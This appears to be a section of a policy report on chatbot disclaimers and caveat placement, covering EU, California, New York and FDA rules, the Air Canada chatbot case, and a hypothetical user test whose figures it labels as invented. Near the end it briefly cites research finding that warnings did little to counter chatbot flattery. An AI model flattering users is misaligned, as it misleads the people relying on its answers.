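Users can ask a chatbot to put each exception beside the advice it limits, but most people will read whatever the developer shows by default. Lawmakers have begun to regulate that default, mostly by requiring a notice that the user is dealing with a machine, which does not indicate whether a particular answer is right.

### What the laws require

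| Rule | Status | What it requires | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applies since August 2, 2026 | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Presence and prominence of a notice |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Notice that a companion chatbot is not human, if people could be misled | Presence and prominence of a notice |
| California AB 489 | In force since January 1, 2026 | No wording that implies care by a licensed professional | Misleading wording |
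| New York A3411 | Vetoed November 20, 2026 | Notice that outputs may be inaccurate | Presence and prominence of a notice |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Revised January 2026 | Recommendations whose basis health professionals can review | Whether a professional can check the advice |

The EU has the most detailed standard for how prominent a notice must be. In July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the transparency obligations in Article 50 took effect on schedule, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a notice must be noticeable, easy to understand and easy to tell apart from its surroundings. A company can't comply by putting the notice only in the terms of use or behind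 layers of menus. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50 does not require a warning about errors, so that standard doesn't apply to Google's health disclaimer, which the Guardian found behind a "Show more" button. If it did apply, the disclaimer would probably fail. Article 50 separately requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but readers usually can't see them. Providers of older systems had until December 2, 2026 to add these marks.

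The Commission expects one prominent notice before the first exchange to be enough in most cases, and it warns providers about habituation, which it calls "banner blindness". It considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary for health, legal and financial advice. Errors do the most damage in those subjects, but reminding readers that the adviser is a machine does not help them find errors. A banner with that message had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

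California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with the user and meet social needs. If a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human, the law requires the company to give a "clear and conspicuous notification" that it is not human. At least every three hours, the company must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. The law excludes chatbots used solely for customer service (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law*, 2025), so it would not cover an airline's assistant that misstates a refund policy.

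California's AB 489 bars companies from using terms, letters or phrases that suggest a licensed professional is providing an AI system's advice, whether in advertising or in the product itself, according to Hooper Lundy's *California passes Legislation Addressing Misrepresentation from Chatbots* (2025). Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025) explains that each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation and that the boards that license health professionals enforce the law. A chatbot called "Dr. Ava, MD" would be an obvious target. The law removes one false reason to trust an answer, but it doesn't prohibit a chatbot with an ordinary name from recommending the wrong dose of a drug.

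The FDA's guidance concerns software that helps health professionals diagnose or treat patients. Under a 2016 law, such software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. Of the five rules, this one comes closest to governing what users understand, because a doctor can't review reasons she can't follow. But a busy doctor may not review them even when she can. The exemption doesn't cover software that gives such recommendations to patients, so it sets no standard for how a consumer chatbot presents its answers.

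### New York's vetoed warning

New York's legislature almost unanimously passed a bill to require warnings about AI errors, but Governor Hochul vetoed it. Two state legislators had introduced the bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several lawmakers, including the two of them (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

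The original version of New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934* (2025) called for a warning "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" that outputs may be inaccurate or inappropriate. That wording could have led courts to ask whether a warning was likely to keep working after users had seen it many times. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), replaced this with a duty to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice". A company could meet that duty even if users had stopped reading the notice.

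The penalty was up to $1,000 for each time a user did not get the notice. A company that left it out of one session each for a million New Yorkers could have owed up to $1 billion. Most of the cost of compliance would have fallen on companies that did not already show a notice on the screen. ChatGPT already showed one, while Grok's was in its terms of service.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would have covered artistic and expressive content as well as factual answers. She thought it might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had also raised constitutional objections. Clyde Vanel, one of the sponsors, hopes for a compromise in 2027. A bill limited to answers about health, law and money would better address Hochul's objection, since a warning about accuracy makes little sense on a poem. But it would still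 require a general disclaimer, which is the kind of warning with the weakest evidence behind it.

Both states have also moved toward regulating what chatbots do. Three weeks before the veto, Hochul signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for minors, and in September California required developers to assess their chatbots' risks to children and undergo independent audits (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Ibrahim's team argues that legislators should test warning labels before relying on them. An audit requirement could include such tests, but a law that only requires a notice gives companies no reason to find out whether the notice works.

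### Liability for a wrong answer

A company may have to pay for its chatbot's mistake regardless of any notices it displays. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if he had already traveled. The answer linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

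According to Blanchard and colleagues, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this argument. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

The airline was liable for a false statement, not for a poor layout, and the decision does not bind other courts. But the case shows that a link gives users limited protection. The chatbot only linked to the page that ruled out late claims, so Moffatt had to doubt the answer before he had a reason to check it. If the chatbot had displayed the relevant sentence beside its answer, he could have seen the contradiction before he paid.

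Air Canada also had a written policy against which it could check every answer about fares, much as a drug company can check an advertisement against an approved label. Most developers of general chatbots have no such reference. Rules modeled on those for drug advertising would therefore suit a company's answers about its own products and policies better than a general chatbot's answers about everything else.

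### What carries over from fair balance

Regulators can judge an AI answer by its net impression, just as they judge a drug advertisement. Suppose someone in Alabama asks how soon a landlord must return a deposit, and a chatbot replies:

> **Your landlord has 14 days to return your deposit.**
>
> If the landlord misses the deadline, send a written demand and keep a copy. You may then be able to sue in small claims court. The 14-day deadline is the rule in New York. Some other states allow up to 60 days.

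The last two sentences correct the first, so the company could say that the answer as a whole is accurate. Most readers would still believe they can demand their money after two weeks. A reviewer who checked each sentence separately could miss this, but would see it at once by asking what a tenant would do next.

US regulators already apply this approach to the marketing of AI products. The Federal Trade Commission required the company DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for claiming, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

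The requirement of comparable prominence is also easy to apply to chatbots. If the chatbot puts the deadline in bold at the top, it can do the same for the state where the deadline applies. A developer can check this by comparing the claim and its limit on the same screen, without setting a minimum type size.

The FDA's rule that a misleading passage must contain its own qualification could also be applied to AI answers. For example, "Your landlord has 14 days" could become "In New York, your landlord has 14 days," which is only three words longer. The qualification would then stay with the claim when a reader copies the first line into an email or a phone notification shows only that line.

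### Where the analogy fails

A drug company knows a drug's main side effects when it advertises the drug, but a chatbot developer usually doesn't know that an answer is wrong when the chatbot displays it. A fair-balance rule can therefore require the developer to show an answer's known limits, such as that a deadline applies only in a particular state, but it cannot require a warning about an error the developer doesn't know about.

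AI answers differ less from drugs when their errors are measured across many answers. A drug label gives the risk of a stroke but doesn't predict which patient will have one. A developer can likewise measure how often its system gets children's doses wrong and tell users the rate. But a patient who develops a side effect may notice symptoms and stop taking the drug, while a wrong dose looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

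An advertisement is also fixed. Drug companies submitted 564 new television commercials to the FDA in 2020, according to the agency, and everyone who saw a given commercial saw the same words and pictures in the same order. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and its presentation depends on the device. A wide monitor may show a caveat that a phone hides behind a button, and a speaker can't convey bold type. A regulator couldn't review all these answers in advance, but it could require developers to test samples across devices and let auditors repeat the tests, much as California now requires audits of risks to children.

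Chatbot companies also have different motives from drug companies, which profit when people take their drugs. A chatbot company earns nothing directly when someone takes ibuprofen, and it may lose a customer if its answer causes harm. But it still has some reason to play down uncertainty, because first-person hedges can put users off.

Advertising inside AI answers, such as the pharmaceutical advertisements in Google's AI Overviews, brings an AI company's motives closer to a drug advertiser's. If the company earns money when a reader clicks on an advertisement for a drug, a prominent caveat about that drug in the answer could reduce its revenue. The case for a comparable-prominence rule would be strongest for answers shown beside advertisements, and a regulator could apply the rule to those answers without covering every use of a chatbot.

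Fair balance also sets no limit on alarming people, a limit drug companies rarely need. An AI company that fears lawsuits and gains little from any single answer might well add so many warnings that readers ignore them or give up on good advice. A rule for AI answers should therefore count both too little warning and too much as mistakes.

### How a developer could test two formats

A developer could compare two formats by showing people right and wrong answers in each and recording what they do. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful model. The study gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or booking a trip, with one sound AI recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement. The instructions never mentioned errors, but a small bonus rewarded careful answers. This encouraged participants to read carefully without prompting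 them to look for mistakes.

In one experiment, the assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences before giving recommendations. These participants spent less time reviewing the recommendations than the others did and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more satisfied, and their general trust in AI did not change. A developer relying on satisfaction and trust ratings would have approved the questions without noticing the harm.

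The following test is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. Format A ends each answer with a paragraph of caveats and a list of links. Format B puts each caveat in the same sentence as its claim, and a button beside the claim opens the exact source passage.

1. The developer recruits 1,600 adults and assigns half to each format. Each half includes 200 people with low literacy.
2. Each person reads 12 answers to questions about health, money or travel, and decides what to do. Two answers contain a planted error. Four are right but include a caveat that applies to the reader, who might be told that she takes warfarin. The other six are right and apply without exceptions.
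3. Every question appears in both formats. For the questions with planted errors, other participants see a correct version, so that an unusually easy or hard question can't favor one format.
4. The software records which sources people open and any web searches they make. Participants say whether they had doubts only after they have decided, because asking earlier could create the doubts.
5. At the end, the researchers correct every planted error, so that nobody goes home with a false dose.

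Before seeing any results, the developer sets three conditions for adopting format B. The format must reduce the share of wrong answers that people act on by at least 10 percentage points, without reducing the share of right answers they act on by more than 3 points. At least 80% of readers must follow a caveat that applies to them. The format must also meet all three conditions among readers with low literacy, tested as a separate group. Each result must meet its threshold even at the unfavorable end of the margin of error, as in label comprehension studies.

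| Invented result | All, A | All, B | Low literacy, A | Low literacy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a caveat that applied to them | 62% | 88% | 49% | 83% |
| Doubted a wrong answer | 31% | 46% | 24% | 40% |
| Checked a wrong answer | 18% | 39% | 12% | 31% |
| Found the error | 12% | 28% | 7% | 10% |
| Acted on a wrong answer | 72% | 58% | 80% | 77% |
| Acted on a right answer | 90% | 89% | 88% | 87% |

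Format B passes when all readers are counted together, but it fails for readers with low literacy because it reduces the rate at which they act on wrong answers by only 3 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

The separate measures show where it fails. Moving the caveats worked well for both groups. Readers with low literacy also doubted and checked more of the wrong answers in format B, but they seldom found the error. The source passages were probably too hard to read. The developer could add a plain-language version beside each quotation and test again. A bolder mark to raise more doubt would not address this problem. If the test had recorded only decisions, nobody could have told which of these two remedies was needed.

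Because format B changes both the caveats and the sources, the test can't show how much each contributed to the fall in wrong decisions. That may not matter to a developer choosing between two finished designs. Separating the two effects would require two more groups, each given only one of the changes.

A single session also can't show whether readers will keep using the buttons. They may stop noticing them, as Vance's students seem to have done with an unchanging warning. To check, the developer could ask the same people to use their assigned format for a month on their own questions, then test them again with new planted errors. If format B's advantage shrank from 14 points to 4, the format would fail its own condition.

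### Automatic checks

A developer cannot recruit 1,600 people each time it changes a font or updates a model, but it can run automatic checks on thousands of answers between user tests. For each test question, a pharmacist or other expert writes the caveat that an answer must contain. A program then collects the system's answers, finds the sentence with that caveat and displays the page at common phone and monitor sizes.

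The most useful check is whether a critical caveat is visible before the reader clicks anything. Others are also easy to automate:

| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The caveat is visible before any click | The reader stops after the first line |
| The caveat is in the same sentence as its claim | The reader doesn't know that warfarin is a blood thinner |
| The caveat's type is as large and dark as the claim's | The design makes people overlook it |
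| The quoted passage appears word for word in the source | The passage is about a different dose or group of patients |

Paquin's experiment with drug commercials is a reason for caution about the third check. White letters on a black band would have passed any contrast test, but fewer viewers noticed them than noticed fainter letters over the picture.

None of these checks would catch a false claim that the experts had not anticipated. An answer that doubled the daily limit for ibuprofen could have the caveat about blood thinners in the right place, include a genuine quotation about prescription doses, and pass all four. The checks also cover only the questions on the experts' list. If the program uses a language model to find the caveat, the model may accept a vague sentence such as "some people should take care".

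Developers may also learn to satisfy the checks without helping readers. A system that put every sentence in bold would pass a check that the caveat is as prominent as the claim, but nothing on the page would stand out. The checks are therefore most useful for detecting when a format has become worse since it was last tested with people, such as when a phone app redesign hides a caveat.

### Objections to more caveats and more testing

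A rule that penalizes missing caveats would encourage companies to include every caveat, which can make readers miss the important ones. In an invented example, 100,000 people read an answer whose most important caveat applies to 3% of them. When it is the only caveat, 80% of those 3,000 people read it, or 2,400. The company then adds five rarer caveats that each apply to a different 0.1% of readers, and the longer list cuts the share who read any given caveat to 50%. Now only 1,750 people read a caveat that applies to them, 1,500 for the main caveat and 250 for the others.

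Shortening the list would be wrong if one of the rare dangers were fatal and the common one mild, so a company has to weigh severity as well as numbers. Unlike a printed label, a chatbot can ask whether the reader takes other medicines and then show only the caveats that apply. But Zheng's results suggest that asking may make readers less careful with the rest of the answer. Participants more often accepted an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about than in a part it had not.

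Another source of doubt is that laboratory participants are probably more attentive than people at home, who may catch fewer errors. Zheng's participants had each completed at least 200 earlier studies with an approval rate above 99%, and about 80% said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI. Even so, in a pilot with 21 people, only one noticed an error that contradicted the sources, and six noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement.

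Inattention matters less for a comparison if it lowers the results for both formats equally, but it matters a great deal if one format depends on careful reading, as format B does with its source buttons. On the other hand, a parent choosing a dose for her own child has more reason to check the answer than a volunteer choosing one for an imaginary child. Only field studies could show how these differences balance out, and Blanchard and colleagues found that such studies of company chatbots are rare.

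Finally, the money might prevent more harm if developers spent it on accuracy. If 500 of 10,000 answers were wrong, then under the invented results above, readers would act on 360 of the wrong answers in format A and 290 in format B, so switching to format B would prevent 70 wrong actions. Halving the number of errors while keeping format A would prevent 180, and it would replace 250 wrong answers with right ones. Readers might become less careful as errors grew rarer, but even if they acted on 85% of the remaining 250, they would take about 213 wrong actions, still well below the 290 with format B.

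Ibrahim's team likewise recommends improving how models behave, because warnings did little to counter flattery. But a developer can often change a format within weeks, while nobody knows how to halve a system's errors on demand. Accuracy also doesn't help readers who miss a true caveat. In the invented test, 38% of readers in format A failed to follow a caveat that applied to them, although the answers were correct.
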